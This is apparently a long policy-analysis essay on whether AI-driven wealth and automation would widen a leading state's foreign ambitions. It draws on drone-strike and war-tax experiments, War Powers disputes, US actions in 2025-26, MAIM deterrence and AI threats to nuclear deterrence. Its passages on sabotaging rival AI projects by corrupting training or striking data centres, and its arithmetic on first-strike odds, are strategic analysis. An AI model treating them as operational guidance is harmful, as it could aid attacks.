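Even the modest advantage of drones may come partly from what readers assume about the mission. Someone who reads that the government has chosen drones may assume that the target was too dangerous for troops, and a more dangerous enemy might seem a better reason to attack. Comparing the answers of readers of the two stories therefore mixes their reactions to the weapon with their reactions to the mission they imagine.

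*The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020) reports three new experiments designed to separate the two. Readers believed that the weather had determined whether drones or ground troops would attack, so they could infer nothing about the mission from the choice of weapon. Their support no longer differed between drones and troops. This corrected the original finding, which Walsh had helped to produce.

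The two sets of experiments apply to different situations. Presidents do not usually choose weapons by the weather, so the original experiments may better predict how people react when a president announces a drone strike today. But if an army used machines for nearly everything, people could infer little from their use about how dangerous a mission was. The weather experiments are a better guide to that case, and they suggest that using machines would win little extra support at the start of a war.

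Europeans also seem to care only slightly whether an attack uses drones or paratroopers. *Comparative Public Attitudes about Drone Strikes* (Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein, 2025) surveyed 5,485 people in Italy, Poland and Germany using the Yemen story, with each country's own forces making the attack. Average support was 3.77 out of 7 for paratroopers and 4.00 for drones, a gap of about a tenth of a standard deviation (d = 0.11). The gap came mostly from Poland, and the difference in Germany was not significant. Some readers of the drone story were also told that drones would put no military personnel at risk. They expected fewer casualties than the story's other readers, but their support averaged only 4.06.

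Information about the victims had larger effects. Support fell when readers learned that drone strikes had often killed civilians (d = 0.27), or that the targets might not be confirmed terrorists (d = 0.23). A government with weapons that were safer for its own troops would still have to worry about what its citizens thought of the victims. The surveys also let readers guess why their government had chosen drones, so even the small European preference for drones may partly reflect the inference problem.

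All these experiments could still miss an important effect of drones, because they make everyone read about the attack. In real life people may never hear of it, so they can fail to restrain their government through inattention as well as approval. *Paying for War* (Kreps 2019) quotes Barack Obama's warning that drone strikes can end up "shielding our government from the public scrutiny that a troop deployment invites".

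The experiments also measured support for starting an attack, but support for the wars in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq started high and fell later. If machines did most of the fighting, there would be fewer deaths to turn the public against a war, so automation might do more to prolong wars than to start them. But casualties can also prolong a war. Research that Walsh and Schulzke discuss found that losses in Iraq led many politicians and citizens to demand a greater effort, so that the dead would not have died in vain. Losing drones is unlikely to provoke the same demand.

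### Taxes, debt and support for war

Democracies long paid for major wars partly with taxes that everyone could see. Britain introduced its first income tax in 1799 to fight France. During the First World War, an American newspaper wrote that the average citizen felt one tax when he reached for his toothbrush in the morning and again when he put on his pyjamas at night. By the end of the Second World War, the top rate of American income tax was around 95 per cent, and the public still supported both the taxes and the war.

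Kreps traces the change to the decades that followed. Americans were willing to pay more tax for the Korean War while they thought it might become a third world war, but they lost enthusiasm once its limited aims became clear. During the Vietnam War, Lyndon Johnson put off a war tax because he feared it would turn people against the war and draw attention to the cost of his social programmes. The tax he eventually accepted was the last American war tax. Tankel points out in *How Are America's Wars Financed?* that the government borrowed to fight in Afghanistan and Iraq, and even cut taxes.

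Kreps gives two main reasons. Nuclear weapons made the great powers avoid all-out war, and smaller wars with vaguer aims did not inspire the same sacrifice. Taxes also stayed high in peacetime to pay for the welfare state, so voters felt they were already paying enough. Other democracies also moved away from war taxes. India's finance minister proposed a tax to pay for the 1999 Kargil conflict with Pakistan, which cost about 0.3 per cent of the country's output. With an election approaching, the government never introduced the tax.

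Voters may be more cautious about war when they have to pay for it through taxes. *Borrowing Support for War* (Flores-Macías and Kreps, 2017) tested this in the United States and Britain by varying how the government would pay for a hypothetical war. According to Peace Science Digest's *War Finance Methods and Public Support for War*, more than 5,000 people took part, and paying through taxes instead of borrowing lowered support by 11 per cent on average and by as much as 16 per cent in some cases. The gap appeared across types of war and among supporters of different parties.

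In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Debt Finance Leads to War and Defense Spending* (2018), Kreps illustrated the larger figure, 16 per cent, as a fall from 50 to 35 per cent, which would make it a fall in percentage points. If it is instead a proportion, support would fall from 50 to 42 per cent. Either change could deprive a leader of a narrow majority, but neither would stop a popular war.

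Who pays the tax also matters. In two experiments, Kriner, Lechase and Cappella Zielinski (2018), in *Self-interest, partisanship, and the conditional influence of taxation on support for war*, found that broad taxes falling heavily on people with lower incomes reduced support for war, while taxes aimed at the wealthy did not. Reactions also depended on party, so self-interest was not the whole explanation.

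These findings suggest that a war tax on AI companies would restrain voters very little, because few would feel they were paying it. A rise in a general consumption tax would probably restrain them more. The shift to consumption taxes that Korinek and Lockwood propose might therefore preserve some of the public's caution, provided the government visibly raised the tax for the war rather than simply borrowing.

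For small wars, though, the American government had largely removed this restraint decades before advanced AI by selling bonds, much as a rentier state's income frees its rulers from depending on taxpayers. An AI windfall would matter more for wars too large to finance mainly by borrowing. If national output doubled, a war that now takes 10 per cent of output would take 5 per cent, and a government might be able to pay for it without asking citizens for anything.

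Data on government behavior support the same conclusion. Matthew DiGiuseppe, whom the Niskanen Center also interviewed, compared countries from 1980 into the 2000s. Military spending rose when a country's creditworthiness improved and fell when it worsened. Countries that faced a threat but could not borrow did not raise their military spending. DiGiuseppe said that countries with access to credit also get into conflicts more often. But easier credit around the world has not produced a general arms race, which suggests that most governments with money to spare do not spend it preparing for war.

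### The 60-day limit and the word "hostilities"

Public restraint also works through the legislature. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution over Richard Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires a president who sends American armed forces into hostilities without a declaration of war to report to Congress within 48 hours. The president must then end the forces' involvement within 60 days of the report's due date unless Congress authorises the operation or extends the deadline. The president can take up to 30 more days if the forces need them to withdraw safely.

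The law does not define "hostilities", which became important in 2011. That March, the United States and its allies began bombing the forces of Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, who was trying to crush a rebellion. Congress never authorised the campaign. By the time the 60 days ran out in May, America's allies were flying most of the strike missions. The Americans mainly supplied fuel and intelligence, but they also attacked air defences and fired missiles from drones.

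Harold Koh, the State Department's chief lawyer, told a Senate committee in June that this did not amount to hostilities. He argued that the mission and the means used were limited, that American forces were in little danger, and that the fighting was unlikely to escalate. The United States had no ground troops involved, had lost none of its forces in the fighting, and was not exchanging sustained fire with the enemy.

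His opponents had good grounds to disagree, because the House committee that worked on the law in 1973 had chosen "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict" and had said that it could include a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired a shot. It is hard to see how such a term could exclude months of bombing. But on one day in June the House of Representatives both refused to authorise the campaign and rejected a bill to restrict its funding. The campaign continued until October.

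Koh relied on all four of his points together, so his argument would not cover a robotic invasion that risked a major war. But a force of machines would nearly always satisfy his point about danger to Americans, however many people it killed. A president could also argue that the law did not apply at all. It covers the "introduction" of armed forces into hostilities, and a drone flown by a pilot in Nevada, or a cyber attack from a data centre in Virginia, arguably does not introduce anyone into hostilities, while an autonomous weapon might have no pilot at all.

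The Trump administration used similar reasoning in November 2025 about its strikes on boats it accused of smuggling drugs from Latin America. It said the strikes were not hostilities, because drones launched from distant ships carried out most of them and the boats' crews could not endanger American personnel. Congress wrote the law after a war that killed more than 58,000 Americans, and this interpretation makes danger to Americans the test of whether hostilities are taking place.

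Courts have generally declined to settle such disputes, so the president's interpretation usually stands unless Congress acts. Congress could rewrite the law to cover unmanned and cyber operations, which would also help bind future presidents. But a 60-day limit would still do little to constrain an operation that AI helped finish in a week.

### From tolerating a strike to wanting more influence

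The experiments measured support for particular attacks or hypothetical wars, not for more foreign bases, new protectorates or a permanent say in how other countries govern themselves. Those commitments last for decades and may require officials, aid and troops, so people could reasonably approve of a drone strike but oppose a larger sphere of influence.

Cheap war may also be more a result of wide aims than a cause of them. In the discussion that Tankel introduced, John Schuessler argued that the United States had sought hegemony since 1945 and promised to keep order in Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf. These commitments drew it into limited wars, and borrowing made them easier to continue. On this account, a benign leading state without such commitments would have fewer occasions to use its cheap weapons. Another contributor, Anthony Dworkin, thought that presidents often kept fighting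 because they feared blame for what might happen if they stopped.

A state can use force without wanting much influence afterwards, as the United States did in Libya. The intervention began as an effort to protect civilians and helped to overthrow a government, at very little risk to Americans, but the United States did not then try to run the country. McKinley, by contrast, already had thousands of soldiers in Manila when he decided to keep the Philippines. A drone strike leaves no garrison or flag behind, so a president has less to become attached to. Robots that could occupy and police a city would be more like McKinley's army in this respect.

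The public's concern with a war's purpose is probably a stronger restraint than its concern with expense or casualties, but leaders can influence what people believe that purpose is. In Walsh and Schulzke's experiments, calling a mission counterterrorism raised support more than replacing soldiers with drones did. A president who wanted to prop up a friendly government abroad might gain more support by describing the rebels there as terrorists than by sending drones instead of soldiers to fight them.

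## Would leaders see their new power late, or act on it early?

Even a president with plenty of AI income and few domestic opponents would have to realise how strong the country had become before expanding its aims abroad. AI may not help much with this, because governments have often been slow to notice large changes in power even when they had good figures. But leaders who expect AI to make their country dominant might expand its aims before they have that power.

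### How governments notice a change

Around 1900 Britain was losing its economic and military lead. In *The Weary Titan* (first published in 1988), Friedberg (2010) asked how British statesmen became aware of this between 1895 and 1905. In Rose's summary, Friedberg found that new ideas about Britain's position spread slowly and patchily among officials, and that occasional crises sped the process up. The government neither revised its view a little each year as the figures came in nor changed it suddenly after a shock, as a rational government might have.

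Each part of the British government judged the matter separately. Officials argued over simple numbers, which were often influential because they were familiar, whether or not they measured the right thing. The resulting policies sometimes ignored serious weaknesses or solved one problem by creating a worse one. Leaders of a rising power would lack the motive that British leaders had to overlook their country's decline, but their government would also have separate departments and favourite statistics.

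In *The Elusive Balance*, Wohlforth (1993) studied how Soviet and American leaders saw the balance of power between 1945 and 1989. The Second World War had destroyed Germany and Japan as great powers without settling how the victors ranked. According to Rose, Wohlforth traced the Cold War's repeated crises to this uncertainty. Both governments would notice that power had shifted, but they disagreed about what the shift entitled them to. Moscow pressed for more influence and prestige, and at first seemed to succeed. Washington resisted because it thought its own resources were larger and more varied. A sharp crisis followed, and the two sides settled for a stalemate until the next apparent shift.

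Perceptions of power broadly followed real capabilities over the decades, but Wohlforth concluded that no single statistic or index could have predicted them. Some leaders badly misjudged other states' power or their own. Randall Schweller, another scholar whom Rose reviews, argued that Stalin made his pact with Hitler in 1939 partly because he overrated France and Britain and expected a long war in the west. Mikhail Gorbachev knew in 1985 that the Soviet Union was falling behind, but he learned how weak it was only after his reforms had begun to expose its weakness.

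A crisis can make leaders recognize power that statistics have shown for years, because statistics mostly measure the resources behind that power. A minister can't tell from steel output or the number of warships whether a rival will back down. Governments can't test this without risking war, and a crisis is the closest they get to a test. It also forces ministers who have been following different figures to agree on one decision. The easy defeat of Spain in 1898 made American leaders recognize their country's power.

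A crisis can also mislead leaders about their country's power. Beating a weak opponent shows little about how the country would fare against a strong one, yet the victory may impress them more than a decade of trade figures.

AI could help with part of this problem by combining every ministry's figures overnight and showing that the navy and the treasury were working from different assumptions. But it could not observe how a rival would behave in a war that nobody had fought. AI itself may also be hard to measure. CNAS warns that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, leaving governments unsure whether they or their rivals had it, and recommends that Washington develop a technically sophisticated way to track progress towards it. Without one, officials might rely on benchmark scores much as British officials relied on familiar numbers.

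Secrecy would make the kind of dispute Wohlforth describes more likely. A government that hid its best AI systems might feel entitled to concessions that its rivals saw no reason to make. It could then be tempted to demonstrate them, perhaps with a cyber attack, which would show its strength sooner than a conventional war could.

### Years of delay and unused power

One can measure the lag in years, or by how much power a state has beyond what its aims require. Suppose that a state's aims always match the power it had L years ago, and that its power grows at a rate g relative to its rivals. Then

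present power ÷ power its aims match = (1 + g)^L

The table compares a slow case, which roughly resembles America's gain on Britain in the late nineteenth century, with two faster ones.

| Growth relative to rivals | Lag | Present power ÷ power its aims match | Unused power, as a share of the old level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 20 years | 1.8 | 80% |
| 10% a year | 3 years | 1.3 | 33% |
| 30% a year | 3 years | 2.2 | 120% |

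Cutting the lag from 20 years to 3 leaves less power unused if growth is 10 per cent, but more if growth is 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, the lag would have to fall below about two years and three months to leave less power unused than a 20-year lag does under slow growth. An AI windfall could therefore shorten the lag while widening the gap between what a state could do and what it was trying to do.

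The lag in years determines how long other countries have to prepare, and the gap determines how far the state's aims could move when its leaders catch up. A neighbour of the fastest-growing state would have three years to prepare for a rival that could suddenly act with more than twice its former strength. If the leaders discovered their new power in a crisis, they might make the whole adjustment within months.

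The calculation assumes that aims eventually catch up fully with power, which is the claim in dispute. It also treats all power as usable, although construction, law and public opinion might keep leaders from using some of it long after they knew they had it.

### Spending power before it arrives

Leaders might act on power they believe is coming, instead of noticing it late. A household that expects a large inheritance may borrow to buy a bigger house now. Similarly, a state that expects an AI windfall might promise to defend a distant ally before it has the ships to do so, trusting that robots will soon build them. Its ambitions would then grow before its power did, making the lag negative.

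Expecting more power can also be a reason to wait. At 30 per cent annual growth, a state's power more than doubles in three years, so if it would have to fight a damaging war for a concession today, it might later get it just by asking. A patient government would put off its demands and protect its lead in AI.

Two things could make leaders less willing to wait. A president with two years left in office may not want to leave the triumph to a successor, and a government that fears a rival will reach AGI first may think it has to secure bases, minerals or allies while it still can. In the second case, fear of losing the race would motivate leaders as much as confidence in winning it.

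### American foreign policy in 2025 and 2026

The United States under President Trump is the obvious place to look for leaders acting early, because they expect a great deal from AI and have been unusually active abroad. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) names AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the fields that "will decide the future of military power". The administration's web page on AI, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, describes a race for "global dominance", with economic and security benefits for the winner.

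Trump himself has been blunter. In an interview in early July 2026, he called AI "bigger than the internet" and said that whoever was number one would win, according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). That month he also said that "America's goal must be to dominate the future". Thomas Greminger, head of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, criticised that remark in an opinion article, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). At an event in late July, Trump predicted that a country that came second in AI would be "second overall", according to IANS's *Trump vows to keep US ahead of China in AI* (2026).

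In the same period the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, struck Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, and went to war with Iran in February. Trump also sought to annex Greenland, a territory of Denmark, a treaty ally. He ruled out taking it by force, and a defence agreement settled the dispute in September. He has also suggested annexing or taking control of Canada and the Panama Canal. In October he told a rally in Florida that he would turn to Cuba once the conflict with Iran was over (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Vows to Turn to Cuba Once Iran Conflict Is Settled*).

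Turse (2026), in *Trump's Secret Wars on the World Keep Expanding*, counted more than 20 military interventions, armed conflicts and wars under Trump. The count measures how active the United States has been, but judging whether its aims had widened would require a comparable count for earlier presidents.

### The administration's reasons

The White House's stated reasons for most of this have little to do with AI. In the strategy, it announced a "Trump Corollary" to the Monroe Doctrine, the nineteenth-century policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas. Under the corollary, the United States would stop migrants and drugs from coming north and prevent rivals from outside the region from basing forces there or controlling ports and other vital assets. The chapter on the Western Hemisphere does not mention AI. The sentence about the future of military power is in the chapter on Asia,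 in a passage about research and deterring war with China.

Trump made his July remarks about second place at an event on electricity bills, where he argued that technology companies should build their own power stations because AI would need at least twice the electricity the country now has. In September, a day after Anthropic's chief executive called for AI development to slow down, reporters asked Trump about regulation. He replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He evidently believes that AI will bring great power. But he has used that belief to justify power stations and light regulation, and none of these remarks linked it to Venezuela, Iran or Greenland.

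The strategy also contains evidence that the government was not anticipating an AI windfall. It forecasts that the economy will grow from $30 trillion in 2025 to $40 trillion in the 2030s. That is growth of 2 to 6 per cent a year, depending on when the economy reaches $40 trillion, and less if the figures include inflation. A government that expected explosive growth from AI would have forecast more. The strategy also criticises earlier governments for overestimating what the country could afford, and it asks allies to pay much more for their own defence. A government already acting on the wealth it expected from AI would presumably worry less about these costs.

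But a published strategy is an imperfect guide to what leaders want. In the same document, the White House rejected global domination and professed a "predisposition to non-interventionism". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, pointed out that the operation in Venezuela came less than a month after the strategy had stressed peace. The White House also wrote that the Middle East no longer dominated American foreign policy, yet the United States was at war with Iran within three months. If the document was such a poor guide to the administration's conduct, the lack of any mention of AI in the Americas is only weak evidence of what the administration wants there.

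### Other explanations

Geography explains some of the targets. An expert who welcomed the strategy in a piece for the Atlantic Council described the Trump Corollary as a logical concern with places such as the Panama Canal, Greenland and the Caribbean. American governments had that concern long before anyone expected AGI, and McKinley's supporters made a similar case for annexing Hawaii.

Trump's own preferences explain more. During his first presidency, he already said he wanted Greenland and proposed invading Venezuela. That presidency ended almost two years before ChatGPT appeared, so expectations of AI cannot have created these aims. Those expectations might still have made him more willing to act on the aims, but so might a more loyal staff or a more compliant Congress.

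The balance of power had also shifted for ordinary reasons. Israel's attacks since October 2023 had greatly weakened Iran, as the White House noted, and this weakness made an American attack less dangerous. The United States already had by far the strongest armed forces in the Americas, so it needed no windfall to seize the president of Venezuela.

The operation in Caracas may have raised American ambitions, as the victory over Spain did in 1898. *Where Trump has threatened to strike next* (Noury, 2026) reported threats against several governments in the week after the operation. The easy victory seems to have made leaders more confident, though some of the threats repeated older demands. If so, the Trump administration was discovering power that the country already had.

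In the February 2026 issue of his newsletter, Nonzero, the journalist Robert Wright questioned the argument, made by many people in Silicon Valley, that the United States must reach superintelligence first because China would misuse the dominance it brings. Wright granted that a Chinese victory would be worrying but asked why an American one would not be. He cited the American attacks on Iran and Venezuela, and earlier uses of force that he considers illegal, including the invasions of Grenada, Panama and Iraq. China, he wrote, had not launched a military assault on a sovereign state since it invaded Vietnam in 1979.

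Wright does not claim that hopes for AI caused the operations, and his list suggests that the United States did not need such hopes to act. It had invaded Grenada in 1983 and Panama in 1989, so it was already willing to use force when its leaders saw a reason. His evidence bears on whether the United States is a benign leading state, since it suggests that with more power the country would have more scope to use force, as it already does.

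The comparison with China is less persuasive. For most of the years since 1979, China was the much weaker country, so realists would expect it to have been more cautious whatever its intentions. The lag could explain a good part of China's record.

### Telling anticipation from coincidence

Planning records would be the most direct evidence. If officials had approved an operation partly because they expected AI to make retaliation harmless or occupation cheap within a few years, they should have said so in memos or later testimony. Spending plans could also reveal this expectation. A government that took on a commitment it could afford only with very fast growth would be counting on the windfall, whatever its leaders told the public.

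If leaders act on the power they expect AI to bring, their aims should widen when their forecasts for AI improve and narrow when the forecasts get worse. Testing this requires knowing what the leaders themselves believed at each date, since a president may never hear about a breakthrough that impresses engineers. Another test is their choice of targets, because leaders preparing for an AI economy should care most about chips, electricity and minerals, and about denying them to rivals. Greenland has minerals, but it also has military value that long predates AI, and Iran's nuclear programme fits the pattern poorly.

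The evidence that AI drove American operations in 2025 and 2026 is weak by these tests. Anticipation is easier to find in AI policy. CNAS recommends that Washington rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal the technology if China develops it first. These are a think tank's proposals, but they would add a large new aim to American foreign policy, and they assume that AGI would confer power. The United States already pursues a milder version of that aim through export controls on advanced chips.

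China provides a rough comparison. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. In July 2026, the same month Trump spoke of dominating the future, Xi Jinping called for measures to prevent AI risks. If expecting AI dominance makes leaders more aggressive, a government less focused on AGI should show more restraint, and Wright's list fits that prediction. But the two countries already differed in their use of force decades before either government thought about AGI. Beijing also has reason to describe its aims modestly, so its military budgets and orders for computing power would be better evidence than Xi's speeches.

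## Could AI make a leading state less ambitious, or could others hold it back?

A leading state might keep its aims modest even if it had a full treasury, automated ministries, a willing public and leaders who knew exactly how strong it was. Influence abroad might no longer be worth the effort, or other states might be able to stop the leading state from gaining more.

### The case for staying at home

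Erica Lonergan of Columbia University and Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that AI should make the United States less ambitious. In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* (2026), they recommend restraint, a foreign policy of avoiding most military commitments and favoring trade and diplomacy over force. Restraint builds on defensive realism, which implies that a secure state has little reason to expand.

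Lonergan and Jensen think the United States is safe because its nuclear weapons would deter China even if China became very strong in AI. In their view, a Chinese lead would matter only if it grew large enough to endanger American territory. They expect wealth to depend increasingly on data, computing power and cheap electricity, much of which a country can produce at home. Amazon alone invested $100 billion in 2025, more than most countries spend on national security. Machines could replace soldiers and intelligence analysts, so the armed forces could shrink without becoming weaker. The United States could also form looser partnerships among governments, companies and state investment funds such as Qatar's, instead of alliances that might drag it into wars.

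The security that nuclear weapons provide is unlikely to make a leading state restrained by itself. They have protected the United States since the 1940s, and it still fought in Korea, Vietnam and Iraq. Lonergan and Jensen themselves describe American strategy since the Cold War as swinging between promoting a liberal order and trying to remain the dominant power.

AI could also make expansion cheaper while making it less valuable. Suppose a distant naval base brings benefits worth 10 and costs 8, a net gain of 2. If growth at home cuts the benefits to 6 but robots cut the costs to 3, the net gain rises to 3, so the state has more reason to want the base than before.

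Savings on soldiers could have a similar effect. A country that mounts ten military operations a year at $10 billion each spends $100 billion. If machines halve the cost of each operation and the government mounts 15 a year instead, it spends $75 billion but uses force 50 per cent more often. A smaller defence budget would therefore be poor evidence that a state had become less ambitious.

Looser partnerships don't necessarily reduce a state's influence. By the early twentieth century, the United States had gained considerable influence over Dominican finances without forming an alliance or annexing the country. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on American AI might find it just as hard to refuse American requests.

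Lonergan and Jensen are recommending a policy rather than predicting one. They note that American military operations seem to be increasing, and that the raids and threats to take land in Trump's first year back in office conflicted with their proposal. Their argument should appeal more to leaders who mainly want safety and prosperity than to those who want glory or want to do good abroad. A benign leading state might well want to stop massacres or topple tyrants, and neither safety at home nor a booming economy would make those goals less attractive.

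### Chips, minerals and new interests abroad

An AI economy's wealth also depends more on other countries than it seems to. American AI relies on foreign chipmakers and, as CSIS points out, on minerals that come largely from China. China controls 98 per cent of the world's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips, and processes 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. It recently imposed export controls on critical minerals during a trade dispute with the United States, then backed down.

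This kind of dependence could make a government more restrained or more ambitious. Lonergan and Jensen want it to seek good relations with suppliers and rely less on tariffs and export controls. But a government that did not trust its suppliers might want troops near the chip factories, or control of the mines, so restraint would be hardest to maintain in the places that AI had made important.

Companies could also push the government to get more involved abroad. Lonergan and Jensen expect the AI industry to influence strategy more than the United Fruit Company did, whose lobbying preceded the American-backed coup in Guatemala in 1954. AI companies want foreign customers, data, staff and minerals. Lonergan and Jensen accept that a policy shaped by these interests would differ from restraint as its supporters originally imagined it.

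A country with AGI might not stay dependent on foreign suppliers. If Davidson is right, it could eventually rebuild their supply chains at home, which would remove one reason to meddle abroad but also end the suppliers' leverage over it.

### Threatening to disable the leader's AI

Other states might also resist. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, proposes a way to do this. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all cognitive tasks.

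Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. They reason that a state is in danger when a rival approaches superintelligence. If the rival loses control of the system, everyone is at risk, and if it keeps control, it can dominate everyone else. The state would therefore try to disable the project first. It could secretly corrupt the model's training, or attack data centres and power supplies with malware or missiles. If every state expected this response, none would dare to try for a monopoly.

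Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They say the urge to sabotage will exist with or without a doctrine, and that the right measures could turn it into stable deterrence.

If MAIM worked, it would be a useful restraint because it does not depend on the leader's character. A president whose ambitions had just grown would face the same threat as one with modest ambitions.

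Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that it would work. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because superintelligence would probably emerge from many small steps, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* focuses on the difficulty of seeing what a rival is doing.

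The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against a plan to destroy a whole industry. Spoiling one training run would take a much smaller attack. But in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Karl Mueller, also of RAND, shows why small attacks have limits too. Everyone would know who had bombed an American data centre, and a large bombardment could bring nuclear retaliation. A state might be able to deny a subtle cyberattack, but such an attack would probably do less damage. If the leader is a year ahead and each successful attack delays it by three months, its rival needs four successes to draw level.

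The rival might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that China could let American laboratories work out how to build AGI, steal or copy what they learned, and hope to put the technology to better use. Beijing might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

Mazarr's deeper complaint is that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by relying on each side being ready to strike first. Nuclear peace rested on each side knowing that it could not win that way. He fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both governments study ambiguous signs and sometimes misread them. He would rather the United States disperse and protect its data centres, and exchange promises with China not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also puts resilience ahead of winning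 the race.

These measures might well prevent a war, but a leading state whose data centres can survive any attack no longer has to fear that expanding its aims will provoke one. Weaker states could make up for this by becoming resilient too. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to develop ways of countering an adversary's AI-enabled forces, and if other countries did the same, they could resist a leader without attacking it first.

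### How fear of being stopped can hurry a leader

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2024), argues that the usual reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to race. Supporters of an American project think superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even nuclear powers. If that is true and China knows it, China has good reason to attack the project before it succeeds, because it might judge a limited war less dangerous than permanent subjection.

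Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of such a war. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then there would be little need to race. The United States might keep the project secret, but a project that size uses too much electricity and too many chips and researchers to hide easily. Or China might think it had a good chance of winning, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spare time for safety. They also cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. A game is weak evidence about real governments, but this one suggests that players who accept the premise find an attack reasonable.

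They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if the other does. Their example gives each country 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so a country should hold back whenever

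10p > 1 + p

or p > 1/9, about 11 per cent. Very little trust would be enough.

The result depends heavily on the 2 points given to winning alone, which reflect Katzke and Futerman's view that even the winner would probably lose control of its AI or its democracy. Those dangers would restrain only leaders who believed in them, and other leaders might value winning alone more highly. If they valued it at 9, they would hold back only if they were more than 50 per cent sure that the other side would too. If they valued it above 10, they would race whatever they expected the other side to do.

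Leaders who do believe they could lose control of AI may still hurry to build it. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build its own.

The threat of sabotage gives a government another reason to rush. Suppose a careful project would take three years and the government expects a 20 per cent chance each year that a rival will wreck it. The project then has about a 51 per cent chance of finishing. A rushed project that takes one year has an 80 per cent chance, or a 72 per cent chance of success if rushing adds a 10 per cent risk of losing control of the AI. The threat would deter this government only if it made success so unlikely, or failure so damaging, that the project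 was no longer worth trying. Mazarr also argues that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the strike.

A leading state might also attack others. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to rivals. A state that had only wanted to be safe could end up bombing foreign data centres to protect its monopoly, greatly expanding its aims in the name of defence.

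### What nuclear weapons protect

Nuclear weapons are an older and better-tested limit on what a powerful state can do. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and nuclear deterrence for Foreign Affairs in 2025, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that even a state far ahead in AI will have to be careful about what it demands of a rival that can answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters the Russians care about deeply.

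In another chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon compares an old-fashioned war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can win even if it is poorer. North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 per cent of America's population, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. By Fearon's reasoning, explosive growth from AGI would not make invading much safer.

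Nuclear weapons offer only narrow protection, because a government will run a high risk of nuclear war to save itself or its capital, but probably not to keep a trade deal or an uninhabited island. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take marginal territory from a nuclear power, or defeat a country with no nuclear weapons, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, including Iran and Venezuela, which the United States attacked in 2025 and 2026. Some could rely on a nuclear ally, but only if the leading state believed that the ally would risk its own cities to protect them.

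### Could AI break nuclear deterrence?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani consider three ways AI might remove a rival's ability to retaliate. It could help find and destroy all the rival's weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the order to launch, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

Finding every weapon is hard because submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean, and mobile launchers can hide under netting or among decoys. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. If an attacker had to destroy 100 hidden targets and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, it would have only a 37 per cent chance of destroying them all. At 99.9 per cent each, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least one survived. The real odds would be uncertain because nobody can rehearse such an attack.

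The other methods have similar problems. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. American planners have discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a missile defence that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Winter-Levy is least sure about cyberattacks, because outsiders know little about the networks involved.

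Govind Pimpale disagrees. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), he argues that the main barriers to a successful first strike are cost rather than physics, so a country with far cheaper engineering and manufacturing might overcome them. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he adds that a strike would be easiest in peacetime, when most weapons sit in known silos, ports and garrisons and only a few submarines are at sea. With five hidden targets instead of 100, a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one gives a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all.

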